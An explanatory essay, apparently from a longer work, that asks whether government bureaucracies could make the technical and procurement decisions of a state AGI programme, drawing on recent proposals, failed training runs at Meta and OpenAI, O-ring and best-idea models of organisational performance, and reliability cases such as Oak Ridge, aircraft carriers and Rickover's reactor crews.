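# Can government bureaucracies make the technical and procurement decisions a large AGI programme needs?

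## What a state AGI programme would be, and why its competence is disputed

A state AGI programme is a large effort, centrally directed by a government, to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. Private companies lead AGI development today, but since 2024 some people, including the members of a US congressional commission, have proposed that a state take charge of it or predicted that one will.

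Most of the argument about such proposals is over whether a state programme would be safer than a commercial race, provoke China or put too much power in one place. Whether a government could run the programme well is a separate question, and a plan with a good purpose can still be badly carried out. Officials might back the wrong method, receive chips a year late, lose their best engineers or accept a contractor's word that a model is safe. If the government had merged or closed the private companies for its programme, no other developer would be left to make up for these failures.

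### Models and officials

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Developers produce one through a training run, a long computation on many chips at once. Compute is the processing capacity used to train and run models, and most of it comes from graphics processing units (GPUs). The finished model consists of numbers called weights. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so protection from spies is a major argument for state control.

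A career official is a civil servant who is hired through the regular process and keeps the post when the elected leadership changes. A political appointee is chosen by that leadership and normally leaves when it does. In the United States, appointees head the agencies and set priorities, while career officials write the requirements, run the competitions between suppliers and check what they deliver. Both work inside a bureaucracy, a term used here without disapproval for an organisation of salaried officials with written rules, fixed ranks and outside review. Reforming hiring or purchasing rules will not address the fear that a president would put an unqualified loyalist in charge, because that fear is about appointees.

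### From contracts to a state laboratory

Officials would have to decide much more under some arrangements than others. Under an ordinary contract, the government describes what it needs, chooses among the bidders, ties payments to milestones and decides whether to accept the result. The company makes the technical choices, including how to design the model, what data to use, whom to hire and when to start a training run. Officials can still fail by asking for the wrong thing or by not noticing that the company has delivered something different from what they asked for.

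A government-directed consortium requires more of officials. Several companies pool researchers and chips under a plan that officials approve. The researchers may stay on company payrolls, so the state doesn't have to hire them, but officials must choose which companies belong, whose method gets the pooled compute, where the data centres go and when a model is ready for use. Rival companies normally each try their own method, but in a consortium someone has to choose among the methods.

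In a state laboratory with its own staff, the government makes every decision, including how much to pay each engineer and whether to abandon an experiment that is going badly. Most US national laboratories fall between this arrangement and contracting the work out, because the government owns them but a university or company runs them.

A government that owns shares in a company can fall at different points on this range. The US government paid $8.9 billion in 2025 for about 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel and took no seat on its board, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. Its special stake in U.S. Steel has given it more influence. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, reported in June 2026 that the administration had used the stake to stop the company closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. A government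 can also move along the range gradually, starting with inspectors inside a company and ending with control of its management, as the United States did with the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008.

### How the proposals arose

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, set off much of the debate in June 2024 with *The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He offered it mainly as a forecast. He wrote that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because startups could not keep model weights from Chinese intelligence and no elected government would leave a decisive weapon to a chief executive. He expected something like a joint venture between cloud providers, AI companies and the government, perhaps through defence contracting, with a core team of a few hundred researchers at a secure site. He did not think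 this required outright nationalisation.

Aschenbrenner himself predicted that the government would be "incredibly late and hamfisted", and his own historical example reflects badly on officials. After Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt in 1939, a committee on uranium took months to give the physicist Enrico Fermi $6,000 for his research. In 1941 the committee ignored a British finding that a bomb was coming for months, and the full-scale American effort, which became the Manhattan Project, began only that December. Aschenbrenner sees a slow start followed by an extraordinary mobilisation, but the episode also shows that officials failed to recognise a correct technical judgement when they were given one.

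Aschenbrenner had an even harder kind of decision in mind for AGI. Officials might have to decide whether to delay the next training run by three months to gain confidence when tests of whether a model is under control are ambiguous, while intelligence reports indicate that China has stolen the current weights and is moving ahead. He wrote that he was not confident a government project would handle this competently, but that leaving it to startups was closer to hoping for luck. He put off the details of the arrangement as "a story for another day".

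Five months later, the idea reached Congress in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), published on 19 November with the unanimous approval of the Commission's 12 members. The first of its ten key recommendations was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The Commission also recommended that Congress give the executive branch broad authority, and the money, to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and that the secretary of defence give the AI supply chain a "DX" rating, which requires suppliers to fill the government's orders first. Despite the comparison with the Manhattan Project, both measures are ways for the government to buy from suppliers, and neither settles who would choose the technical direction.

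Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, made that complaint within days in *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered*, an essay in his newsletter *Hyperdimensional*. He found that the recommendation was the fullest account of the plan anywhere in a report of nearly 800 pages. He asked who would lead the programme, whether the companies would merge and, if so, who would choose between their distinct approaches to AGI, and whether the many foreign citizens on their staffs could take part. He also doubted that the Department of Defense would find the best mix of data centres for training, which can stand almost anywhere, and data centres that serve users, which need to be near cities. Ball explained that the priority rating would put the government first in line for every GPU that Nvidia sells and every electrical transformer the project needed, although it would not let the government seize private assets.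 The Commission did not say how officials would decide what to order.

### The dispute over competence

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought say that a single project could use all Western compute, which should speed it up. But they also list several things that could cancel the gain. A centralised project would probably be more bureaucratic, fewer projects could mean less innovation, and China might try to slow the Americans down, for example by blockading Taiwan. They discuss bureaucracy in only one sentence and don't estimate how large its effect would be. Their tentative verdict against centralising rests on the concentration of power, so it would stand even if the state managed the project very well.

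Two teams with identical chips can progress at very different speeds, because their results also depend on thousands of small choices about experiments and code.

John Wentworth, who researches how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, thought Hadshar and Davidson had missed the biggest effect of centralising, which he argued would be to slow progress massively. Asked whether the American nuclear programme had slowed in this way, he said no, but he denied that it was a case of centralisation. He said almost nobody in the West was spending money on a bomb before the Manhattan Project, so the government started the work instead of merging existing projects. AI is in a different position because several large companies are already at the frontier. Wentworth preferred to compare it to fusion power. He said many fusion projects were under way in the 1960s and people were learning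 quickly, but progress became very slow after the field centralised.

A reply argued that the causation ran the other way. The present boom in fusion startups seems to follow from better magnets, electronics and manufacturing. If the lack of these held fusion back in the 1960s, the field probably centralised because fusion was hard and expensive, and it would have stalled anyway. Wentworth answered by describing how the funding was allocated. Supporters of the tokamak, a doughnut-shaped machine that confines hot gas with magnets, could show how performance would grow with size and what a machine of the necessary size would cost. They won most government funding for about half a century, and Wentworth thinks far better designs went undiscovered for lack of support.

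We cannot decide between them from fusion alone, because nobody can inspect designs that were never found. The mechanism Wentworth described is still worth taking seriously, because AI developers have growth curves too. Ball explained that a model's prediction error falls in a regular way as data, compute and model size increase. Such a curve gives a programme director a defensible reason to put the whole budget into one line of work, and with a single public funder, the other lines have nowhere else to get funding.

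Some people would welcome a slower programme because it leaves more time for safety research. One of the two Forethought authors rejected this trade-off, arguing that a bureaucracy that reduces competence in general would also prioritise safety work poorly.

The philosopher William MacAskill took the opposite view, with reservations. *An international project to develop AGI*, also written for Forethought, proposes a body modelled on Intelsat, the international satellite organisation. Democratic countries would hold shares in it, and the United States would have 52% of the votes. The body would hire one or more companies to develop the AI, but its members would reserve certain major decisions for themselves, each requiring two-thirds of the vote: which company to hire, what limits to set on the principles the AI follows, when to deploy a model, and when to release its weights. MacAskill named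 "worse decision-making and bureaucracy" among his main hesitations. He has since become more hesitant for reasons unrelated to management, partly because he now thinks it more likely that ordinary commercial incentives will solve the problem of controlling AI. Under his design, officials would not run the daily research, but governments would still have to choose the right company by vote.

Thierer objected to any degree of state ownership, including the 50% public stake in large AI companies that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed. He argued that officials would end up choosing which firms to support and which technical solutions to build, and that bureaucracies are good at preserving what exists. His main historical case is the Civil Aeronautics Board, the agency that set American airline routes and prices until reformers concluded that only abolishing it would end the airlines' influence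 over it. This case is good evidence about a regulator with power over a whole market, but less direct evidence about an agency with a single thing to build.

The strongest demands for state control have little to do with management. The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argued at the end of October that a weapon of mass destruction should not stay in the hands of a few rich men. Days later, in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, he ruled out compensation for the owners, called this a matter of sovereignty and proposed using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. The DX rating rests on the same law but, on Ball's account, does not extend to seizure, so Ackerman would need a power beyond that rating. That autumn the business professor Kim, in *Why we need a TVA for AI*, pointed to the Tennessee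 Valley Authority, the public body that took over dams and electricity in the American South, as a precedent for public control of computing, power and data. Running computing as a utility would still be difficult, but it would require fewer judgements about research.

### What governments have proposed since

As of early November 2026, no government appears to have announced that it will develop frontier models with its own staff. South Korea has come closest to joint ownership. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that the government plans to invest 4.7 trillion won in equity, possibly in a special company that would bring together the country's leading developers. Of that, 3.9 trillion won would go on 10,000 Nvidia GPUs and 800 billion won on training data. Companies would build the model and have to match the public money.

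Officials have already had to make choices about the plan. In the country's earlier project, which began in 2025, companies competed in knock-out rounds, with the aim of reaching at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said the ministry had to decide whether to aim for a mid-tier or a leading model, and whether to keep giving GPUs to competitors or pool everything. The ministry asked the competing companies, which favoured pooling. They were also the companies best placed to receive the new money, so a ministry without its own experts would find it hard to judge their advice, even if it was right.

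The plan has also changed quickly. On 30 September the ministry said that it had not decided on a special company (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*), but two days later Ryu described one as an option. By 11 October the selection of the earlier project's two finalists had been postponed from the end of the year to February, and Lee (2026) found that the division of labour between the two projects was still unclear (*Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*).

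Washington has taken a different approach. President Trump's new "Super Intelligence Force" will coordinate agencies and report on AI risks within 120 days, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Its reported task does not include developing models. Daws (2026) wrote in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that its head may let the industry set up a body to regulate itself. The Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme, applies AI to scientific research. Trump has said only "I might" about taking public stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. After the November elections, Rob Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* listed measures that might pass, such as tighter protection of model weights and compulsory reporting of incidents. These measures would regulate companies but leave the technical decisions to them.

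### Compared with whom

MacAskill began his assessment by asking what the realistic alternatives were, and officials' competence should be judged the same way. If officials do not choose the method, buy the chips and judge the safety tests, executives and engineers at a handful of companies will, and they have their own incentives and make mistakes too. Aschenbrenner's case depends on this comparison, since he conceded that the government might do badly but held that the companies would do worse.

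The state would not necessarily be more cautious than the companies. CoinGape reported that in September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic backed a deliberately slower pace of development, and that Trump rejected the idea, citing competition with China. If the government alone had set the pace then, development would probably have been faster.

Auditors and legislators publish the failures of government programmes in detail, while a company that wastes a training run can usually keep it private. The long public record of delays and overruns therefore shows that governments fail, but not how often companies would have failed at the same task.

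## The decisions an AGI programme has to make

A developer of frontier models makes a long series of technical decisions, and most of its research computing goes on work other than the final training run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Only 9.6% of that went on the final runs behind released models, and the rest went on experiments, generating training data and models that OpenAI never released. Final runs accounted for 22.6% of the spending at the Chinese developer MiniMax and 12.3% at its competitor Z.ai. These are rough estimates for three companies, but all three spent far more on working out what to build than on the final runs.

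The final run is still expensive. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, on 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. Values near the middle of those ranges give a cost of roughly $400 million. Budgets have since grown, and OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. A national project could be even larger. Berg and Ho (2025) calculate in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* that the peak annual budgets of the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, as shares of the economy, would now be $122 billion and $244 billion.

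A programme has eight main decisions to make, roughly in the order below. The timings vary with its size.

| Decision | Money at stake | Time available | When an error shows | Can the programme undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research direction | Most of the research budget | Months or years of experiments | Often only when a rival does better | Yes, but the lost time does not come back |
| Chips and network | Tens of billions of dollars a year at the largest companies | A year or more before the run | When the whole cluster first runs together | Only by buying again |
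| Site and power | About $8 billion for a national project's power supply | Four months to five years | When chips arrive and there is no electricity for them | Rarely |
| Data | The run that uses it, some $400 million for GPT-4.5 | Months before the run | During the run or in the final tests | By repeating part or all of the run |
| Training settings | The same run | Weeks or months of trial runs | Within minutes or only at the end | Usually, from a saved copy |
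| Stopping or restarting a run | $1.4 million to $7.2 million a day for a cluster like GPT-4.5's | Hours | Hours to weeks later | Yes, apart from the lost days |
| What to test | Little directly, but a missed flaw can cost the run | Before the run begins | Sometimes only after release | Later tests can still find the flaw |
| When to deploy | Sales, reputation and public safety | Days to months | Within days, or much later for rare dangers | Yes for a hosted model, no for published weights |

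Some of the least reversible decisions come early, and officials might have to commit to a site well before researchers know which methods it will serve. Berg and Ho calculated that a national project could gather the equivalent of 27 million H100s, which would draw 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Power plants of over 3 gigawatts have usually taken about five years to build, although Berg and Ho think the government could claim gas-fired capacity that companies already plan to install in 2027.

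### Costly errors at Meta and OpenAI

Private companies find these choices hard too. *Meta Superintelligence* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Zhou, 2025) reports that Meta dropped a ten-year-old data-centre design for a new one, then changed course again about a year later and began housing chips in tents without backup generators to save time. Meta may have to switch off some of those chips on the hottest days.

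Meta's largest known failure was Behemoth, the biggest model of its Llama 4 family. According to Lockwood's *Llama 4*, Meta trained it on 32,000 GPUs and more than 30 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), then abandoned it before release because it performed poorly. At $2 per GPU per hour, a cluster of that size costs about $1.5 million a day. Meta has not published a full explanation, but Patel and colleagues, who analyse the chip and data-centre industry, have given their own.

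One decision is how to design attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to earlier ones. The computation it requires grows with the square of the text's length, so Meta divided the text into blocks. In most of the model's layers, the first token of a block then had no access to anything before it, which damaged reasoning that ran across a boundary. Patel and colleagues believe that Meta lacked the tests on long texts that would have revealed this.

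Behemoth was also a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, called "experts". Meta began with a method that gives every expert an equal load, which uses chips efficiently in training but works badly when the finished model generates text one token at a time. Meta switched methods partway through, which produced a worse result than using the second method from the start would have. During the run, it also switched to data from its own web crawler before testing its cleaning process at that scale. Patel and colleagues attributed these problems to competing research directions and the lack of a leader who chose between them.

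Several of these choices were defensible when Meta made them. Meta had avoided mixture-of-experts designs for Llama 3 to keep training stable, and Wolfe, in *Llama 4*, points out that switching to them brought it into line with successful competitors such as DeepSeek. Patel and colleagues themselves consider data from a company's own crawler generally better. Meta also got some use out of Behemoth by training two smaller models with it, but their release went badly. The review *Llama Does Not Look Good 4 Anything* complained that Meta's benchmarks looked selected and called the results of a private test on long texts "historically bad".

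OpenAI finished GPT-4.5 after about two years of work by hundreds of people. At launch it charged 15 to 30 times as much for the model as for its predecessor, GPT-4o, and was unsure whether it would keep offering it to developers (Fortune, 2025). Less than seven weeks later it announced that it would withdraw the model from its developer service in July (*GPT-4.5-preview model will be removed from the API on 2025-07-14*). OpenAI intended the replacement, the cheaper GPT-4.1, as a rough equivalent. It had misjudged whether a much larger model would be worth what it cost to run. The training run was not a technical failure, since users had liked GPT-4.5 more than its engineers expected. OpenAI then changed direction with GPT-5, which Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* describes as an exception to the company's habit of scaling up about a hundredfold with each generation.

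The run itself required many difficult judgements. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, quotes OpenAI's engineers as saying that signs of serious trouble proved harmless about half the time. Stopping for each of them would have wasted millions of dollars, but ignoring them all could have ruined the model. A bug in a simple summation in PyTorch, the open-source software the team was using, caused several faults with different symptoms. When the team voted on the likely cause, that explanation got the fewest votes, according to the quotations in Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*.

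OpenAI's tests may also have misled the company. Patel and colleagues say it measured progress on its private code, which the model should never have seen, and discovered during the run that staff had copied parts of that code from public sources. The model had memorised those parts, so some of its apparent gains were not real. OpenAI's engineers have since called the same code their best test.

A member of one team attempting a tenfold jump in scale said the old software was at the edge of what they could keep up with. The national training run that Berg and Ho describe would be about 500 times larger than that of any mid-2025 model. More money would not remove all the delay in scaling up, because each trial run has to finish before the next, larger one can use its results.

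### When one failure spoils the whole

In several of these cases, one bad component damaged work that was otherwise good. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, put this situation into mathematics and named his model after the seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Expected output is

E(y) = k^α × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × n × B

Here n is the number of tasks, each done by one worker. A worker's quality, q, is the share of the product's full value that remains, on average, after that worker has done the task. B is the output per worker, with one unit of capital, if nobody makes a mistake. Capital is k, and α measures how strongly output responds to it.

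The qualities multiply, so small differences matter more as the number of tasks grows. If 100 tasks each go right 99% of the time, they all succeed in 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, of cases. Raising the rate to 99.9% per task, an improvement that would be hard to notice in any single worker, raises the programme's chance of success to 90%.

More people can't make up for poor work in this model. Kremer's example is that two mediocre quarterbacks do not equal one good one. If a single weak department halves the quality of just two tasks, output falls by 75%, however good everyone else is. A skilled worker is therefore worth most among other skilled workers, and Kremer showed that this leads competing firms to group people of similar quality together. A state laboratory that hired a few brilliant engineers and surrounded them with careless colleagues would waste most of what it paid for.

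In other jobs, two mediocre workers do produce as much as one excellent one. Jones adds these jobs to the model as a second class in *The O-Ring Sector and the Foolproof Sector*.

Computer hardware illustrates the multiplication. *MoFa* (2025) recounts that when Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected failures in 54 days, or about one every three hours. If we count every failure against the chips, each chip still averaged nearly six years between failures, so failures were frequent because there were so many chips. In the usual form of training, all the chips work in step, and *LLM360 K2* (2025), an account of a run on only 480 GPUs, explains that the failure of one forces the whole job to restart.

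Such failures rarely ruin a run, because developers save copies of the model at intervals and resume from the latest one. *L4* (2025) puts the average loss from a hardware failure at 1.5 hours of training and another 5 to 10 hours of recovery. If recovery took that long, a run with a failure every three hours would never advance, so Meta must have recovered much faster. The O-ring model fits best where staff don't notice the fault. They notice a dead chip because it stops the job at once, but bad data or a flawed attention method can damage a model for weeks.

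Kremer also considered work done in sequence, where people can discard a faulty item before they do more work on it. The best workers then belong at the end, since a late mistake wastes all the earlier work. In an AGI programme, they belong on the final stages of training and the checks before release.

### When the best idea decides

When a programme chooses research directions, a hundred failed ideas do little harm if one success replaces them all. Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2010), in *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea*, observe that most organisations looking for something new would rather have 99 bad ideas and one outstanding one than 100 that are merely good. In their model, the result depends on the average quality of the ideas, their number, how much they vary in quality, and how well the group can tell which is best.

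Suppose that researchers' talent follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with average μ and standard deviation σ, and that each person's talent is independent of the others'. The expected talent of the best of n people is then

μ + σ × mₙ, where mₙ = n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

φ(x) gives the relative likelihood of a person being at level x, and Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ is the chance that all the others fall below that level. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (Cook, 2026) gives the expected distance between the best and the worst as 3.08 standard deviations for 10 people and 5.02 for 100. Because the bell curve is symmetrical, the expected best is half that distance above the average, or 1.54 standard deviations for 10 people and 2.51 for 100.

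Among 10 researchers from a group whose average is one standard deviation higher, the best is expected to be 1 + 1.54 = 2.54 standard deviations above the ordinary average, slightly more than the 2.51 expected for the best of 100 ordinary researchers. In this model, an employer that can recruit only ordinary researchers needs about ten times as many to match an employer that can recruit from the better group. The next tenfold increase helps less, since the best of 1,000 ordinary researchers is expected to be only about 3.2 standard deviations above average. Gwern's *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives an upper bound of σ√(2 ln n) on the expected best of n people, which rises very slowly as n grows.

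The variety of ideas matters as much as their average quality. If σ doubles, so does the distance between the best idea and the average one. A very large programme may have less variety, because trying a risky idea that fails costs more when the run is bigger. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* suggests that the richest laboratories may keep to proven methods for this reason, while poorer ones try unusual methods that could save compute.

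Officials also have to recognise the best idea. In a University of Washington table, the expected value of the second best of 10 proposals is 1.00 standard deviation above the average, so choosing it instead of the best loses more than half a standard deviation. If officials' ratings have a correlation of r with the proposals' true merit, their choice is expected to be r times as far above the average as a perfect judge's choice. With 100 proposals and a correlation of 0.5, that comes to 1.25 standard deviations, less than a perfect judge would get from 10 proposals. Girotra and colleagues found in their experiment that groups were weak at judging their own ideas, however they organised the work. An agency that asks for many more proposals without improving its judgement may gain little.

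### What the two models leave out

Both calculations assume that steps fail independently, which is not true of real programmes. If the same cause makes many steps fail together, the chance that all 100 succeed can be anywhere between 37% and 99%. The PyTorch bug was a shared cause of this kind, and fixing it removed several faults that had seemed separate.

In the search for ideas, correlation does more harm. If half the variation in researchers' ideas comes from something they all share, such as the same training or a director's preferences, the expected best of 100 falls from 2.51 to 1.77. About 16 independent researchers would do as well.

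Neither model includes learning. Kremer's workers have a fixed quality, but developers improve from one run to the next. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) describes one model that lost a lot of progress whenever its developers restarted training. A month later they trained a larger model with better software, saved copies more often and lost much less. While training its 2022 model OPT-175B, Meta found that when the model's errors began to grow, developers could go back to an earlier copy and continue with a lower learning rate, which makes each adjustment smaller (*OPT* (2022)). A programme that puts everything into one enormous run has fewer chances to learn.

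The bell curve is also an assumption. If a few researchers are much further ahead of the rest than a bell curve implies, the best-idea model understates how much they matter.

### Thousands of small decisions

The eight decisions in the table are the ones that reach a director. One reply to Hadshar and Davidson's essay on a single Western project argued that the speed of research depends more on thousands of smaller decisions made by people much lower down. It listed 15 kinds, including how to debug a run, whom to promote, which internal tools to build and how to pass knowledge between teams. The effects of even meeting structures and coding standards could add up, so a badly run organisation with ten times the budget might make less progress than a well-run one.

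The reply gave no measurements, but Kremer's arithmetic makes the claim plausible. His q can represent a small loss of value as well as a complete failure. If 100 poor habits each slow a team by 1%, the team works at 37% of its potential speed. Berg and Ho estimate that merging American resources would give the largest project four to five times as much compute. If speed rose in proportion to compute, the merged project would still be faster despite these habits, but a proportional increase is unlikely because experiments have to be run one after another.

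The reply also argued that a single project would probably be less well managed than the best of several competing companies. This applies the best-idea model to organisations. If management quality varies independently among five companies, the best will on average be 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, while a single new project will on average be at the mean. A government could avoid some of that loss by choosing the best existing company to run the project, if it could identify that company. One of the essay's authors tentatively agreed that centralising might slow progress, but said that a large enough gain in compute could change his mind.

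### Which decisions are of which kind

Research direction is the clearest best-idea decision. Choosing what to test is partly a best-idea decision too, because one well-designed test of long reasoning might have exposed Behemoth's flaw no matter how many routine tests missed it. But running the tests is O-ring work, because a little copied code can make the results worthless. Chips also involve both kinds of problem. A programme needs to find only one good design among those on offer, but then thousands of chips, cables and switches all have to work together.

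Decisions about site and power, data, training settings and how to handle interruptions are mainly O-ring decisions. A site with everything except a grid connection is useless, but opening it doesn't require a new kind of substation. Checking and written procedures help most with these decisions. Some still need judgement, as when an engineer has to decide overnight whether a strange reading justifies stopping the run.

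Deployment belongs with them because it comes last and because one overlooked danger can outweigh everything that went right. How much harm a mistake does depends partly on how the model is released. OpenAI could withdraw GPT-4.5 from its own service within five months, but Meta had published the weights of its smaller Llama 4 models and could not get them back.

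## What ordinary staff can do precisely

An organisation's error rate depends on how it divides the work, trains people for it and checks the result, as well as on the quality of each worker, which Kremer's O-ring model treats as fixed. A state programme may therefore be able to prepare data or operate a huge cluster reliably without relying on people who almost never make mistakes. Some organisations make very few serious errors with ordinary staff, meaning competent people hired through normal channels rather than the few whom leading AI companies compete for.

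### The operators at Oak Ridge

During the Second World War, the Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated uranium-235, used in the Hiroshima bomb, from the heavier and far more common uranium-238. Its machines, called calutrons, sent a beam of charged uranium through a magnetic field, which bent the path of the lighter atoms more sharply. Operators had to watch the meters and adjust the knobs. Kenneth Nichols, the army engineer who oversaw the plant, worried that this work might take hundreds or even thousands of PhDs, according to ANS Nuclear Cafe's *General Kenneth Nichols and the Manhattan Project* (2025). Tennessee Eastman, which ran the plant, instead trained young local women and did not tell them what they were making.

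The physicist Ernest Lawrence, whose Berkeley laboratory had developed the process, sent his own team to start up each new unit before Tennessee Eastman took it over. In a 1965 interview, the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *General Kenneth Nichols's Interview*, Nichols recalled telling Lawrence that the women were producing more than the PhDs. Lawrence answered that his people were not trying. He then had them try, and the women still produced more. Nichols explained that an operator would turn the knob as instructed and go back to her knitting, while a physicist would wonder why the needle had moved and "start fiddling". In his 1987 memoir, he compared the women's training to that of soldiers.

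The story of the contest depends on Nichols, whose interview some twenty years later appears to be the earliest account. He gave no production figures. The first comparison was also unfair to the physicists, because they were running the newest units, which nobody yet knew how to operate. Nichols did not say whether the two teams had equivalent machines in the trial that followed. He remembered the operators' average schooling as less than eighth grade, though other accounts describe them as high-school graduates. The Department of Energy and the National Park Service explain the result slightly differently, saying that the operators called a supervisor when something went wrong instead of looking for the cause themselves.

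The general claim has better support than the contest. A month after Nichols spoke, the same interviewer talked to three of Lawrence's staff in the museum's *Wallace Reynolds’s, Duane Sewell’s, and Elmer Kelly’s Interview*. Kelly said the women could run the units "better than those that did know", and Reynolds agreed that the women were content to leave things alone. They did not mention a contest, but they had little reason to exaggerate the operators' skill at their colleagues' expense.

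Other jobs in the same plant did need experts. The physicist Robert Thornton, who led development of the second stage of separation, recalled in *Robert Thornton's Interview*, from the same museum, that explaining the machines to the operators was useless and that they made the right adjustments anyway. But he left the chemistry to technically trained people, who had to recover enriched uranium scattered all over the equipment. An average atom went through the plant about five times, so losing 20% on each pass would have left only a third. The second stage worked so badly at first that people were coming to believe nobody could run it, so Thornton's technical group ran about half of the first building themselves to prove that it could be done.

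The calutrons also tolerated operators' mistakes, which only reduced output slightly because each unit worked independently and staff could take one out while the rest kept running. The case is therefore good evidence that people without scientific training can do delicate, repetitive work, but weak evidence about work in which one mistake ruins the whole job.

### Landing aircraft with a crew of beginners

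Mistakes on an aircraft carrier can kill people within seconds. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, studied carriers alongside air traffic control and a Californian power grid. Researchers now call such bodies high-reliability organisations because they do dangerous, complicated work for long periods with very few serious accidents. The carriers were the most surprising of the three because their crews were young and changed almost completely about every 40 months.

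When an aircraft lands on a carrier, it catches a cable, and sailors have to set the four engines that control the cable to match the aircraft's speed and weight. If they set the engines for a heavier aircraft, the cable can tear out the hook, and if they set them for a lighter one, the aircraft can roll off the deck into the sea. By April 1987, aircraft had landed on the carrier Enterprise 250,000 times, which took about a million settings, and no recorded setting error had led to the loss of an aircraft. Experienced sailors estimated six or seven serious errors across the fleet in twenty years, and Rochlin and colleagues put the rate at about one in a million. The Navy did not record wrong settings that somebody corrected in time, so nobody knows how often the checks were needed.

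The crews achieved this partly by splitting the task. A separate team set each engine, in a separate compartment, so one team's mistake could not spoil all four. Up to a dozen people around the ship listened in, and crew members repeated the settings in two other places. Experienced listeners paid attention mainly to departures from routine. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck who saw a danger had a duty to stop flight operations without asking permission. Superiors did not punish sailors who turned out to be wrong, and often publicly praised those who were right.

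Crews also trained constantly. Before a deployment they spent many weeks handling single aircraft and many more building up to a full deck. When the Navy cut two weeks from one carrier's preparation to save money, the risks to people and equipment rose visibly. Written procedures recorded past errors and prohibited the actions that had caused them, but no manual explained how to make the whole ship work smoothly. Chief petty officers held much of that knowledge. They were long-serving specialists who moved between similar ships and taught the beginners.

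A new agency would not have people like the chiefs. When Rochlin and colleagues were writing, the Soviet navy was fitting out a large carrier and had no experience of operating one. They expected it to need several training cycles of perhaps two or three years each before it came close to Western performance, and thought it would probably lose lives in the process.

Air traffic controllers make few errors for different reasons. Their employers select them carefully, train them for a long time and keep them, and the rules leave a wide margin for error, such as five miles between aircraft. American aviation also collects reports of near misses, so investigators can study errors before they hurt anyone. Since 1976, pilots and controllers have been able to report their mistakes in confidence to NASA, which does not regulate them, and a pilot who promptly reports an unintended violation can usually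 avoid a penalty.

### Rickover's selected crews

Admiral Hyman Rickover ran the US Navy's reactor programme from the late 1940s until 1982, and admirers often cite the programme as proof that a government can operate a dangerous technology safely. The Navy says no reactor on its ships has ever had an accident. Its operators learn from detailed written procedures and train for about a year, roughly half in a classroom and half at a working reactor or a training plant.

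But Rickover chose the most able people he could get. He looked for officers with strong academic records and interviewed every candidate himself, and enlisted sailors needed high scores on entrance tests. Most were not physicists, and the Navy taught them what they needed to know. The programme is therefore better evidence for combining selection with drill than for drill alone.

The early research on high reliability does not fill this gap. Drawing on his experience of naval nuclear work, Soule points out in *HRO 15a Beyond Weick and Sutcliffe* that the research covered flight decks and commercial reactors but not carriers' propulsion plants. According to *Organizing for Reliability*, the units studied were also not necessarily typical of the organisations around them. The Navy lands aircraft with very few errors, yet it received the carrier Gerald R. Ford about two years late and billions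 of dollars over budget.

### The arithmetic of checking

Checks can make up for a surprising amount of human error. Suppose that a job has n steps, that a worker gets each one wrong with probability e, and that k independent checkers each catch and correct a share c of the errors that reach them. The chance that the whole job comes out right is

(1 − e × (1 − c)ᵏ)ⁿ

If workers get each step right 95% of the time and nobody checks them, they get 100 steps in a row right only 0.6% of the time. One check that catches 90% of errors raises this to about 61%, and a second, equally good and independent, raises it to about 95%. To do as well without checks, workers would have to be 99.95% accurate, making one error for every hundred they make now. Adding two competent checkers will often be easier than finding such workers.

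The second check helps much less if both checkers tend to miss the same errors. If it catches only half of what the first one missed, the chance of complete success is 78%. If both miss exactly the same errors, the chance stays at 61%, and adding more checkers who also miss them will not raise it.

Rank can produce a blind spot as easily as training can, because staff may defer to a superior they are supposed to check. In 2001 the submarine Greeneville surfaced beneath a Japanese fishing-school ship, sank it and killed nine people. APSF (2003), an American newsletter on patient safety, reported that a reliable crew had become unreliable within hours, and that two crew members whose jobs required them to question the captain's actions had not done so.

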